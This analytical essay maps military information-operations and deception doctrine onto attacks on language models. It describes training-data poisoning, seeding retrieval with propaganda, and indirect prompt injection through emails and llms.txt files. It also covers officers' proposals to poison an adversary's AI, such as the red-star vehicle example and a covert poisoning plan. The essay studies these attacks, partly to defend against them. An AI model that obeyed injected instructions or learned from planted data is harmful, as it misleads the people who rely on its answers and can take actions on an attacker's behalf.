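# Military information-operations doctrine and the manipulation of language models

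## Information operations and the ways outside text reaches a language model

Information operations are the military use of information to influence, deceive or disrupt an opponent's decisions. They include leaflets, broadcasts, forged documents, radio jamming and break-ins to computer networks, and armed forces have had written doctrine for them for decades. In recent years, officers, lawyers and security researchers have applied the vocabulary to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use it to describe propaganda sites that seem to publish more for web crawlers than for readers, instructions hidden in web pages or emails for a model to follow, and influence campaigns whose operators have a model write the posts. Whether the vocabulary fits depends partly on what militaries mean by it and partly on how outside text reaches a language model.

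### What information operations consist of

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Information Operations* (2012), defined these operations by their intended effect on decisions. Forces combine tools that act on information to "influence, disrupt, corrupt, or usurp the decision making" of adversaries while protecting their own. By this standard, a leaflet that everyone reads has failed if nobody acts on it, while a severed cable may have succeeded if it delays an order by a day.

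Earlier editions of the same manual defined information operations by their parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists five: psychological operations, military deception, electronic warfare (jamming, for example), computer network attack and defence, and operations security (keeping one's own plans from leaking). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2018) explains that psychological operations seek to persuade, while military deception seeks to mislead. In 2022 a new joint publication replaced the manual and sorted the work into four tasks: informing audiences, influencing foreign actors, attacking and exploiting their information and networks, and protecting friendly ones. It also retired the term "information operations", though people inside and outside the armed forces still use it. None of these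 versions of the doctrine requires lying, and the Congressional Research Service notes that factual information sometimes works better than deception.

British intelligence used deception in the spring of 1943, when the Allies were preparing to land in Sicily and wanted the Germans to expect them elsewhere. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, intelligence officers dressed the body of a homeless Welshman as a Royal Marines major, shackled a briefcase to his wrist and had a submarine leave him off the coast of Spain. The briefcase held a letter in which one British general told another about a coming attack on Greece, with Sicily as a diversion. Any true report about Sicily that reached Berlin would then look like part of the diversion. Spain was neutral, but the planners counted on Spanish officers to pass copies to the Germans, and the officers did. On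 14 May Hitler said that Greece and Sardinia needed reinforcing, and he ordered a panzer division from France to Greece and infantry divisions out of Italy.

The British reached Hitler indirectly, through what deception planners call a conduit, a channel that carries false information to the decision maker they want to deceive. They checked the results by examining the returned letters, which showed small signs that someone had slid them out of their envelopes, and by decoding German messages about the troop movements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later named these two kinds of evidence. A measure of performance records whether the audience was exposed to the material, and a measure of effectiveness records whether anything changed as a result. Even a measure of effectiveness leaves some doubt about the cause, since Hitler already feared for the Balkans and other Allied ruses were feeding the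 same fear. The distinction also applies well to language models. A propaganda page in a web archive is evidence of exposure, and a chatbot's altered answer is evidence of an effect on the chatbot. Showing an effect on people takes further evidence, such as someone acting on that answer.

### Training data

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next in the text so far. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Training data is the text (and, in many models, images) that the developer uses to make these adjustments.

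*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, examines the stages of training a language model and who could tamper with each. Pre-training uses an enormous, only partly curated amount of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning then uses much smaller sets of sample instructions and responses to shape how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the kind the raters prefer.

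Almost anyone can add text to the first stage by putting up a web page. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its sources only in outline, but for Claude Opus 5 it reports crawling the web from March 2024 to July 2026, with possible exposure to "most forms of publicly available online data" (Anthropic, 2026). Developers also use other people's crawls. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web nearly every month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. AI companies train chatbots on that archive, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The later stages are harder to reach, because an attacker must be, or corrupt, a data supplier, a paid rater or an employee. But those stages use smaller datasets, so each planted example makes up a larger share of the data.

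Publishing a page does not guarantee that a model learns from it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the technical document that accompanied the model, mentions removing duplicates and filtering with classifiers, so a thousand copies of one article may count for little more than one. Outsiders cannot see which text remains, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by an Irish research group that grades such disclosures, finds that Anthropic describes its training data mostly at a high level. Anyone who wants to show that a commercial model was trained on a propaganda network's text therefore has to rely on public archives or the model's behaviour.

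Text that has shaped a model's parameters can affect its output for as long as someone runs the model, though later training may weaken the effect. The text itself can last longer. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's director, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools.

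PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that Alex Reisner, a journalist for *The Atlantic*, checked the storage records and found no sign that anyone had modified a content file since 2016. Skrenta and Reisner disagree sharply about whether Common Crawl was frank with publishers, but both describe the archived text as lasting. A page that was online for only a week before its owner took it down may still be used to train a model years later, if a crawler copied it during that week.

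The means of removing text are correspondingly weak. A site's owner can block a company's training crawler through robots.txt, a file of rules for automated visitors, but Anthropic describes such a block as covering the site's future material. Since 30 October 2026 the company has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal. These measures help owners who want their text left out, but the owner of a propaganda site wants it included, and the people it lies about have no similar control. Opt-outs may also make the remaining data slightly worse when reputable sources leave, and CNN, NBC and USA Today are among 20 publishers that have opted out of Common Crawl. The effect could be small, since developers also train on private datasets.

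After training, only the developer can do much, either by filtering the data and retraining or by trying to edit the finished model. Hershkovitz judges the editing techniques immature and costly. He is inconsistent about how far the danger has already materialised. In his summary, he calls data poisoning (planting material in training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants) "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but in his technical chapter he concedes that attacks on the successive training stages "remain largely theoretical in deployed LLMs". His main cases fit the second statement better: a 2016 chatbot that users steered in real time, tampering with public datasets, a medical dosing model, and a propaganda network whose text may later reach training data.

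### Retrieval

In retrieval, a system fetches web pages or documents while it answers a question. It finds text that looks relevant and adds it to the model's input, so the model can use that text when it writes the answer. The model's parameters don't change.

The large providers collect web pages for search separately from pages for training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs one crawler for training data and another for its search index, and a site can admit one and refuse the other. A third program visits a page when a user's question requires it. Anthropic also uses three separate programs for these purposes. A newspaper or a propaganda outlet can therefore keep its articles out of training and still appear in a chatbot's answers.

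Anyone with a website can try to reach a model this way, but the page has to appear in the search results, so people compete for high rankings and target subjects on which little else exists. Inside a company or ministry, the system may search an internal document store instead of the web, and then only people who can add or edit files can plant text. The effect lasts while the page stays up and the search keeps returning it, and answers that draw on other pages are unaffected.

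Site owners can remove text from retrieval faster than from training data. OpenAI says its search results take about 24 hours to reflect a change in a site's robots.txt, but that those rules may not apply to visits triggered by a user. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* recommends that owners take the content down. They can also put it behind a password, use a tag to tell search partners not to index it, or ask the company to block an address they can prove they own. Everyone else can use a form to report content that breaks the company's usage policies or local law, but a slanted article about a foreign war may well break neither. In practice, the provider and the search companies it works with hold the power to remove someone else's propaganda from retrieval.

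Hershkovitz sometimes uses "data poisoning" to include tampering with the sources that retrieval draws on. His narrower sense, tampering with training data, is more useful because a provider can remove a bad page from an index in a day but cannot so quickly remove something a model has learned.

### The prompt, its attachments and tool results

The prompt is the text a model uses to produce an answer. It includes the user's question, and usually standing instructions from the company that built the product, the earlier conversation, any attached files, and the results of tools such as a calendar, a mailbox or a program that runs code. It also includes any retrieved pages, which deserve separate treatment because a search brings them in, whereas a file or an email arrives because someone sent it or the user attached it.

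Many people besides the user can therefore add text to a prompt. When a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, every sender contributes, including strangers. If a sender includes a sentence that the model treats as an instruction, the result is indirect prompt injection, so called because the sender is a third party rather than the user. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish specifically for language models, and found prompt injections in a few of them.

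Text that enters during a conversation normally affects only that conversation, with two exceptions. Some products save notes from one session for use in the next, and those notes can include a planted sentence. A model with tools can also take actions that outlast the conversation, such as sending an email that can't be unsent. A user who notices the text can remove it by deleting the file or starting a new conversation. The company running the product can screen incoming text or limit what the tools may do.

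### Tool, channel and target

A language model can play different roles in an information operation. One is as the attacker's tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a paper for a Helsinki centre that advises European and NATO states on hybrid threats, finds that influence networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, largely to do what they did before at lower cost and on a larger scale. In this role, the operator simply types a request, without needing to manipulate the model, and the audience is still human.

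The model can also be the channel to that audience. Seeding uses it this way by publishing web content in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it. The most commonly cited example is the pro-Russian Pravda network. The model passes the material on, as the Spanish officers did in 1943. Hershkovitz stresses that the user may never see the original manipulation, only its trace in an answer from a system the user trusts. He adds that the manipulation need not persuade the end user directly. That is true of the propaganda page, which the user never opens, but the campaign still needs somebody to believe the chatbot's answer.

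Finally, the model can be the target when the attacker wants the system itself to do something, such as forward a confidential file, approve a payment, or leave a report out of the pile marked urgent. No human has to believe anything false, and the attacker would prefer that no human notices. Whether the model is a channel or a target depends on who decides. A model that summarises field reports for an officer is a channel to the officer, but the same model becomes a target if it has authority to discard reports by itself, even if the planted text is the same.

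### Threat models

Security engineers handle such differences by writing a threat model, a structured description of what they want to protect, from whom, through which entry points and with what defences. Suppose a foreign ministry uses a chatbot to prepare a daily press summary. The ministry wants to protect the summary's accuracy, the likely adversary is a network of propaganda sites, the entry point is retrieval, and a list of approved sources would be a sensible defence. If the ministry then connects the chatbot to its mailbox, that list does not stop hostile emails. The ministry now has to protect its correspondence from anyone who has the address, and the obvious defence is to require a person's approval before the chatbot sends a message.

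Doctrine works in the opposite direction, from the opponent's decision back to the information that might change it. Hershkovitz thinks policymakers and engineers talk past each other, with policymakers using the terms of deterrence and decision advantage and engineers those of optimisation and benchmarks. Military planners have long practice in thinking about the channels that carry information, about patient, well-funded hostile states, and about whether an operation changed anything, but they gained that practice against people. In 2012 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still defined the target audience as "an individual or group", and held that norms and beliefs help to govern human behaviour while only rules govern systems. A language model fits neither description well, because it learned from what people wrote and nobody wrote down the rules by which it answers. Does doctrine that militaries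 wrote for human opponents help us understand attacks on models?

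## What published military doctrine says about machines as targets

Armed forces call their official guidance doctrine. In *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the American manual on military deception, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to follow it except in exceptional circumstances. An officer's article proposing to poison an adversary's AI carries no such authority, whatever the officer's rank. American doctrine has recognised for about twenty years that machines make decisions worth interfering with, but it still gives forces one set of methods for attacking machines and another for influencing or deceiving people. A language model does not fit neatly into either category of target.

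### Automated systems as relevant actors

The joint publication *Information in Joint Operations* (JP 3-04), which replaced the old information operations manual in 2022, uses "relevant actor" as a basic term. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* reproduces its definition of relevant actors as "individuals, groups, populations, or automated systems" whose capabilities or behaviour could affect the success of a campaign, an operation or a single tactical action. A system needs no beliefs or intentions to meet this definition. An air-defence computer that decides when to fire meets it, and so would a language model that sorts an enemy's intelligence reports, if the sorting changes what the enemy does.

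JP 3-04 keeps the older, narrower definition of a target audience, "an individual or group selected for influence", which leaves out automated systems. Under this wording, an American planner may treat a machine's behaviour as important to an operation but cannot choose the machine as an audience. JP 3-04's general statement of purpose, that the joint force uses information to affect the "perceptions, attitudes, decision making, and behavior" of relevant actors, fits awkwardly with both definitions. A supply-management program has behaviour and, in a loose sense, makes decisions, but it has no attitudes.

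American doctrine treated machines as targets well before 2022. In the 2006 edition of their information operations manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff named "adversarial human and automated decision making" as a target. The 2012 definition mentioned only decision making, and JP 3-04 later named automated systems again. The 2006 phrase shows that the idea of a machine as a decision maker is older than the current enthusiasm for AI, but it is poor evidence that the Pentagon foresaw attacks on language models, because nobody then had today's chatbots in mind.

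Some of the joint language about automated systems concerns supplying and protecting the force's own systems. The U.S. Army's *Information* (2023) summarises what joint doctrine calls the information function. Forces use information to change or maintain other people's perceptions, attitudes and "drivers of behavior", and to support human and automated decision making. This support consists of spreading a shared understanding through the joint force and protecting its data, networks and morale.

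The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes a broader phrase from JP 3-04, which defines the information environment as everything, from culture and language to technology and physical surroundings, that shapes how "humans and automated systems derive meaning" from information. By this definition, a machine can derive meaning, and language and culture may affect how it does so. That describes a language model better than a radar, but a definition this broad doesn't commit anyone to acting on it.

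### People to influence, systems to attack

The Army defines information as data in context to which a receiver assigns meaning, and the receiver may be a human or an automated system. Different receivers can assign different meanings to the same data. In the Army's example, a company commander sees an enemy platoon move into an assault position and takes it for the front of the main attack, while the battalion commander, who has other reports, judges it a feint.

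The Army lists twelve drivers of human behaviour: attitude, bias, cognition, culture, desire, emotion, expertise, instinct, language, memory, narrative and perception. It says leaders must understand these if they want to inform or influence an audience. It gives no such list for machines, which assign meaning according to their programming, although the Army adds that some systems with AI do so through "environmental experience" that goes beyond it. One of its examples resembles a modern language-model product. The system searches, sorts and collates publicly available information, picks out events and trends from around the world, and sends alerts to its users.

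The Army then names several things that can impair an automated system, including electromagnetic attack, physical signals (sounds, images or vibrations) and data poisoning, which it classes as a cyberspace attack. It does not explain at that point how poisoning works or who might attempt it. A sound or an image reaches a system through its ordinary inputs, without a break-in, and so does the text of a web page when a language model retrieves it. But "impair" suggests making a system work less well, while someone who seeds the web with propaganda wants a chatbot to work normally and give the wrong answer.

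The Army divides its information activities into five kinds: enable, protect, inform, influence and attack. Influencing means altering "the opinions, attitudes, and ultimately the behavior" of enemies and other foreign relevant actors. Against an enemy, the methods are deception and military information support operations, the manual's term for psychological operations, which work on emotions, motives and reasoning. Planners draw on experts in the target's language, region and culture. Attacking means targeting the enemy's data, communications and command systems through physical destruction, jamming, cyberspace attack or action against satellites. Read literally, the definition of influence also covers machines, because joint doctrine counts automated systems as relevant actors, but the methods are designed for people, and cultural expertise is of little use against a system such as a fire-control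 computer.

There are exceptions to this division. One possible effect of a cyberspace attack is manipulation, which the Army describes as controlling or changing information or systems in enemy or neutral cyberspace, for example by spoofing or falsification. Manipulated data can mislead an enemy commander or leave the commander's staff unsure which of their data to trust. Elsewhere the Army tells commanders to "disrupt or deceive sensors". It also points out that an enemy's view of events depends partly on social media and other public information, which staffs process "by both technical and human means" before it reaches a decision maker. Every step in that process is an opportunity to interfere, and a language model that summarised foreign news for a general staff would be one such step.

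Suppose American forces wanted an enemy's chatbot to repeat a false story about a fuel shortage, and published the story on a dozen websites. This operation would be hard to classify. It looks like publishing, which belongs with influence activities, but its first effect is on a machine. It does not look much like a cyberspace attack, because nobody has entered the enemy's network or changed a file there.

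How an activity is classified matters because each type has its own approval process. The Secretary of Defense approves information support programmes as part of a regional or functional commander's plans. Cyberspace attacks also need the Secretary's authority, but they go through the process for selecting military targets and require coordination with other government departments. Army units may not conduct military deception on their own, although a local commander may run a smaller tactical deception with approval from two levels up. A planner who wanted to plant material on the web would first have to determine which type of activity this was, and the Army's definitions do not make that clear.

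### Deception and the decision maker

The Joint Chiefs define military deception as deliberately misleading an adversary's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the friendly mission. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) describes how planners work backwards from an objective, such as making the enemy hold an armoured reserve out of the battle for its first 36 hours. They then identify the target, who is the person with authority over that reserve, and the desired perception, which is what this person must believe to hold it back.

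Planners next write a story that would lead the target to the intended belief. They choose observables, signs the enemy can detect that support the story. They also look for competing observables, signs that would reveal the truth, and try to hide them. The Army requires that the target decide to act or not to act, so a plan that changes only what the target believes has not met its objective.

The signs reach the target through conduits, such as the channel that carried the letter the Spanish copied for the Germans in 1943. A conduit often contains filters, which the Army defines as points along the way that combine, summarise or slant the information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call a conduit simple if it has no filters, and complex if it has filters that might change the content, add context or alter the timing. An intelligence analyst fits the Army's definition of a filter, and so does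 a language model that condenses a hundred web pages into a paragraph.

This is probably the most useful thing deception doctrine offers on language models. A planner who thought of the model as a filter would want to know which claims the model keeps when it condenses material and what context it adds. Delay would matter too, because a planted page could affect an answer soon after a search engine indexes it, but a claim that has to enter through training data might need many months, by which time the battle would be over. The Joint Chiefs suggest checking, in order, whether the target saw the event, whether the target concluded that it was real, and what the target did ("see, think, do"). A chatbot in the conduit adds a stage before the first check, because the model may retrieve a false report and then leave it out of the answer.

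Sensors and intelligence services are usually part of the conduit. The U.S. Army warns planners that enemy surveillance and reconnaissance is "normally not the target", and that they must distinguish intermediate channels from the intended target. According to the Army's account in *Information*, for example, Allied aircraft destroyed many German coastal radars in the weeks before D-Day but deliberately left some working around the Pas de Calais. On the night of the invasion, small patrol boats towed barges and blimps fitted with radar reflectors towards that coast. The radars correctly detected the reflectors, and their operators reported an approaching fleet. German headquarters began to move reserves to meet it, while the real landings took place in Normandy.

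A force that wants to deceive an enemy through a machine needs the machine to keep working and its users to keep trusting it. The Army tells planners to balance the need to disrupt an enemy's capabilities against the need to preserve some conduits to the decision maker. The same would apply to an enemy's language model. Poisoning it so crudely that its answers became obviously unreliable might slow the enemy's staff, but it would also close a conduit for later deception.

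The joint definition does not specify that the decision maker must be human. Its target is whoever in the adversary's organisation has authority to make the decision, and a commander could in principle give that authority to a program. But the Army describes targets as "key individuals", and everything it asks planners to find out about them, including their biases and appetite for risk, assumes they are people.

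The U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) comes closest to describing the deception of a machine. The Marines describe sending out information to inform, influence or deceive "an observer or targeted system", and they want to exploit the "cognitive and functional components of threat systems (human and machine)". The same chapter repeats the joint definition of military deception unchanged. The quoted phrases suggest that the Marines had machines in mind, but they do not describe a method for deceiving machines.

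In American doctrine, deception in support of operations security targets a foreign intelligence service rather than a particular decision maker. It feeds the service false, confusing or misleading signs so that it cannot easily interpret what friendly forces intend. The enemy does not have to do anything in response. If a force scattered contradictory web pages about its movements, expecting an enemy's AI to collect them, the effort could fit this category more easily than military deception proper.

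### Magruder's principle

Deception planners also have a set of maxims, which the Army traces to game theory, history, social science and the study of decisions. One of them, Magruder's principle, is that it is easier to keep a target believing something than to change the target's mind. In 1862 the Confederate general John Magruder had to delay a much larger Union army on its way to Richmond. The Union commander, George McClellan, already thought he faced a large force, and Magruder gave him reasons to keep thinking so. Likewise, the D-Day planners knew from reconnaissance and intercepted messages that Hitler expected the landing at the Pas de Calais, where the crossing was shorter and air cover was better, and they reinforced that expectation.

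Magruder's principle applies only partly to language models. It does apply to the person who reads a chatbot's answer. Someone who already suspects that a government is corrupt will more readily accept a false story about its corruption. For the model itself, the closest equivalent to an existing belief is whatever most of its training text supports. A planted claim that agreed with that text might be easy to get repeated, but it would change little. Propagandists often want a model to repeat something new, and they may do best on a subject where it has hardly any text to draw on. Researchers call such a subject a data void, because few reliable sources exist and whoever publishes on it dominates the results. Magruder's principle doesn't cover this case, because it compares keeping a belief with changing one, and in a data void the model has little resembling a belief to keep or change.

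Other maxims are tied even more closely to people. To help three warships escape from the French port of Brest in February 1942, the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the weather. The ships then sailed. The jamming acted on the radar, but the deception relied on the operators getting used to it. Another maxim warns that people distrust valuable information that comes too easily. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft came down in Belgium with genuine plans for an attack on the Low Countries, and the Belgian authorities took the plans for a trick. A web crawler does not treat easy access to a page as a sign of deception. A developer can filter out doubtful sites, but that decision is based on the source rather than the effort needed to find it.

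Jones' dilemma, named after the British scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones, may carry over better. Deception gets harder as the target gains more channels for checking the truth, but each extra channel the deceiver controls makes the lie more convincing. A system that answers from ten retrieved pages has ten chances to find a contradiction. If one publisher controls eight of them, the apparent agreement could mislead the system or its user. The maxim rests on experience with human targets, so researchers have to test whether a given model notices that the eight pages share an origin.

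### The rule about American audiences

The Army limits whom its forces may influence. A note under its description of the influence activity reads, "U.S. audiences are not targets for military activities intended to influence." Forces may inform Americans, which means giving them accurate facts and letting them make up their own minds. The Army also reprints the Defense Department's principles for public information, which prohibit propaganda in public affairs programmes.

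This rule is easier to keep with leaflets, which an aircraft can drop over a single valley, than with web pages. A page that a military unit publishes for a foreign model can also enter the crawls and search indexes that American chatbots use, and an American may then receive its claims with no sign of where they came from. The note in the Army manual is about targets and intentions, so on a narrow reading, a unit does not break it if the claims reach an American by accident.

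RAND describes a broader duty to manage the risk that Americans see material meant for foreign audiences. This is part of the job of the principal adviser on information operations, a position the Pentagon has under federal law. Seeding text for language models would make that risk hard to manage, because the publisher does not control which models take up the text or who uses them. In its public affairs advice, the Army already tells commanders to assume that whatever they communicate locally overseas will spread worldwide.

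### NATO

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (2023) still uses the term "information operations", which the US Army has dropped, and applies it to a staff function. Information operations staff analyse audiences, plan activities, coordinate them with the rest of the operation and assess the results. The doctrine describes a world in which "humans and automated systems observe, conceive, process, orient, decide and act" on information, but it gives machines much less attention when it sets out what NATO forces should do. It defines information activities by their focus on "creating cognitive effects" and calls its approach behaviour-centric. The British edition prefers "audience-centric", on the grounds that people's decisions determine the outcome of a competition.

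NATO divides the information environment into cognitive, virtual and physical dimensions, which are subdivided into seven layers. It regards the cognitive dimension as decisive because thinking drives behaviour, and it encourages planners to see every layer except the cognitive one as a possible communication channel. Stored data, software and online services belong to the virtual dimension, so under this scheme a chatbot is a way of reaching people. NATO gives AI one active role, noting that "non-sentient actors" can use it to run online personas, but it is the people those personas address who are the audience.

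NATO defines an audience more loosely than American doctrine does, as any individual, group or "entity" whose interpretation of events and later behaviour may affect the outcome. One could argue that a language model interprets events and so qualifies. NATO's tools for analysing audiences would be of little help in analysing one, though, since they examine such things as culture, institutions, gender and motivation.

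NATO doctrine is more definite than American doctrine that deception targets people. It describes deception as "a psychological process" that depends on learning, motivation and human thinking. Planners may reach the decision maker indirectly by influencing groups or sensors, so here too the sensor is a means of influencing a person. But NATO also wants forces to "degrade, disrupt, deceive, destroy or deny" the capabilities that help adversary leaders understand their situation, and some of those capabilities are machines. NATO's separate work on cognitive warfare also focuses on people. The term is a broad label for contests over how people think and decide, and critics dispute what it adds.

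### China and Russia

The Chinese military does not publish the operational regulations that correspond to American joint publications, so outsiders rely on its textbooks, newspapers and journals, which mix teaching with argument. Its best-known concept in this field is cognitive domain operations, which aim to change what people perceive, believe and decide, and through that how they act. The US Department of Defense's 2023 annual report on China's military power described the concept as a blend of older public-opinion and psychological warfare with modern internet technology. Chinese writers expect AI to be one of several technologies that make these operations easier, and they treat it as a tool for influencing human targets. This does not show that Chinese planners have ignored their adversaries' models, because a concept about human minds is an unlikely place to discuss attacks on software.

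In the Russian military theory of reflexive control, one side works out how its opponent reasons, then supplies specially prepared information that leads the opponent to voluntarily make the decision the first side wants. The standard English account is *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004) by Timothy Thomas, an analyst of foreign militaries for the US Army. The information can be true. For example, a force might let an enemy see that one road is heavily defended so that the enemy chooses the other. American deception planners also judge success by the opponent's decision, but reflexive control puts more weight on imitating the opponent's reasoning.

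Of these ideas, reflexive control may extend most naturally to machines, because a program's reasoning may be easier to imitate than a general's. An attacker who can obtain the same language model as the opponent can test prepared text on it as often as necessary. Russian officers were considering how computers affect reflexive control by the 1990s. Thomas reports that one of them, Colonel S. Leonenko, thought computers could make it either harder or easier. An opponent with a computer can process more data and may see through the attempt, but a computer lacks human intuition and may miss what an experienced officer would sense. Leonenko was writing about the computers of his time, and modern language models make this contrast less clear. Any staff that puts a model between its sources and its commander still faces the question of whether the model makes reflexive control harder or easier.

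### What doctrine can show

Published doctrine is evidence of what a force intends and the terms its staffs use in planning, but not of what the force can do or has done. The details that would matter most here may also be secret. The Joint Chiefs put their section on how cyberspace operations contribute to deception into a classified appendix, and the Marines removed an appendix of supplementary guidance from their public edition. The Army uses the term "technical effects" for further capabilities that depend on classified methods, but does not describe them. Published doctrine may also be deliberately misleading. Thomas lists publishing distorted doctrine among the techniques that a Russian general, M. D. Ionov, recommended for misdirecting an enemy's decisions.

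Practice can also fall short of doctrine. After interviewing experts and holding a workshop, RAND found that the Pentagon had no department-wide plan for using generative AI in influence activities, and that investment and training were lacking. RAND mostly discusses AI as a tool for analysing audiences, drafting and testing messages, and judging results, but it also says the military's own training data needs protection. The table compares the texts and concepts.

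| Text or concept | Status | Who or what it targets | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Information in Joint Operations* (2022), as quoted by RAND | Official US joint doctrine | Relevant actors, including automated systems; a target audience is an individual or group | Covered by the general term "automated systems" |
| U.S. Army, *Information* | Official US Army doctrine | People for influence; data, networks and systems for attack | AI may assign meaning beyond its programming; data poisoning can impair automated systems |
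| Joint Chiefs of Staff and U.S. Army deception manuals | Official US doctrine | Adversary decision makers, reached through conduits | No role in the core definitions, though a language model fits the definition of a filter |
| U.S. Marine Corps, *Deception* | Official US Marine Corps doctrine | Adversary decision makers; also "an observer or targeted system" | Enemy systems are both "human and machine" |
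| NATO, information operations doctrine | Official alliance doctrine | Audiences, mainly through effects on thinking; also command systems | AI can operate online personas |
| Cognitive domain operations | Chinese military concept, known from Chinese writings and US reporting | What people perceive, believe and decide | A means of influencing people |
| Reflexive control | Theory in Russian military writing, described by Thomas | An opponent's reasoning and decisions | Predates language models; computers may expose the attempt or fall for it |

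## Proposals to deceive or poison an adversary's AI, and their legal limits

American doctrine counts automated systems among the actors that matter to an operation, but it gives no method for deceiving them. Several officers and military lawyers, writing in their own names, have proposed methods or examined the law on them. Most wrote for websites run by two institutes at West Point, the US Military Academy, with notices that the views are the author's and not those of the Army or the Pentagon. Their essays are good evidence of what some officers think is worth trying and which objections they expect, but they do not show that any force has adopted the ideas. None of the proposals rests on an experiment by its author, and most concern cameras, radars and target-recognition software, so applying them to language models requires extrapolation.

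### Quicksilver's ghost army

Operation Quicksilver was part of the deception plan for D-Day. The Allies invented an army in south-east England, put General George Patton at its head, and let the Germans conclude that it would land at the Pas de Calais. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* that data poisoning uses the same underlying method. In their comparison, the invented army corresponds to the poisoned data, German analysis to the model, and the German decision about where to concentrate defences to the model's output.

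Their purpose was to protect American systems, and in their main example the United States is the victim. The Army trains software to recognise enemy armoured vehicles from more photographs than its analysts can check. An adversary who suspects this paints a red star on any vehicle that might be under surveillance, so the software learns to identify enemy vehicles by the star. When war comes, the adversary removes the stars and the software misses the vehicles. The adversary could also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the software identifies the people in them as combatants.

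As in Quicksilver, the deceiver does not have to break into anything, because the victim collects the false material and draws the wrong conclusion by its normal procedure. The comparison is weaker for how the victim weighs the material. German intelligence could check several kinds of source against one another, so the Allies had to feed false material to all of them. The Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, by serving Army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, describes how the Allies did this. Real and fictitious units exchanged increasingly frequent radio messages, as they would before an invasion. German reconnaissance aircraft found fake headquarters, signal stations and equipment, and double agents supplied enough detail for the Germans to work out the imaginary army's organisation.

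Training a language model includes no such cross-examination, so a false sentence affects the model's parameters in the same way as a true one. The effect depends roughly on how often a claim appears and how well it fits the surrounding text, and developers' filters cannot check every statement. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, illustrates the difference with a squad of soldiers. An enemy has secretly altered their training programme to teach them to rush to the centre of any room with a red carpet. Real soldiers would ask their instructors about such a strange rule, but a model would just learn it.

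Someone who poisons a model's training data does not have to convince a suspicious analyst, but faces difficulties that the Quicksilver planners did not. Patton's appointment impressed the Germans because they thought him too important to waste on a diversion. A single web page among billions has no comparable weight in training, however striking its contents, and researchers have to measure how much planted text makes a difference. The Allies could also read German messages to see whether the deception was working, while an outsider can rarely inspect a military model or its training data.

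Retrieval resembles the 1944 case more closely, since the system compares a few current documents and the user may be able to open them. In either case, a staff with a poisoned model would still have satellites, intercepted messages and prisoners to question. Starck and colleagues treat the model as equivalent to the whole of German analysis, but in most headquarters it would be only one part of the analysis.

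### Deceiving the commander's AI adviser

Askew and Salinas draw a different lesson from D-Day. They argue that because sensors now make armies so hard to hide, planners should focus on how the enemy interprets what it sees, which means fooling both the commander and the AI that informs the commander's staff. They recommend supplying data that is accurate but misleading. At Cannae in 216 BC, for example, the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's army, including the weaker troops in the centre. They attacked there, as he wanted, and his stronger forces closed in from the sides.

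Their alternative is to make the AI useless and destroy the staff's trust in it. A force could flood the system with false signals, present it with situations unlike anything in its training data, or attack the sensors that feed it. A planner would have to choose between the two approaches for any one system, because the first works only while the staff still rely on the AI.

The essay's argument is weakest where it moves from deceiving people to deceiving software. Askew and Salinas rely on a version of Magruder's principle, which has good historical support for commanders but applies only partly to models. A model's training data may favour a different story from the one the officer reading its reports expects. A deception that has to work on both must fit both the training data and the officer's expectations, and the essay gives no example of anyone achieving this.

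Chinese military writers have been making similar plans under the name "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a scheme, published in the Chinese military's newspaper, for attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. The data attacks include inserting junk or corrupted examples and altering how a vehicle appears to radar and heat sensors. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side used decoy guns and imitation unit signatures to draw fire from an opponent with AI-assisted targeting. The opponent gave away its positions by firing and lost more than half its fire units. The exercise is better evidence than an essay because troops practised the deception, but they used decoys on a training ground, so it does not establish whether China can corrupt another country's training data.

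### Conti's case for covert action

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute in June 2025, makes the most direct proposal to poison an adversary's AI. In it, Major Aaron Conti, an Army lawyer, proposes that the United States corrupt the training data of foreign military AI before a war starts, so that an enemy drone, for example, misidentifies American vehicles. The operation would be a covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American role. The president would have to approve it in a formal finding, and Congress would have to be notified. An intelligence agency would lead with technical help from the Pentagon, an arrangement Conti compares to the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

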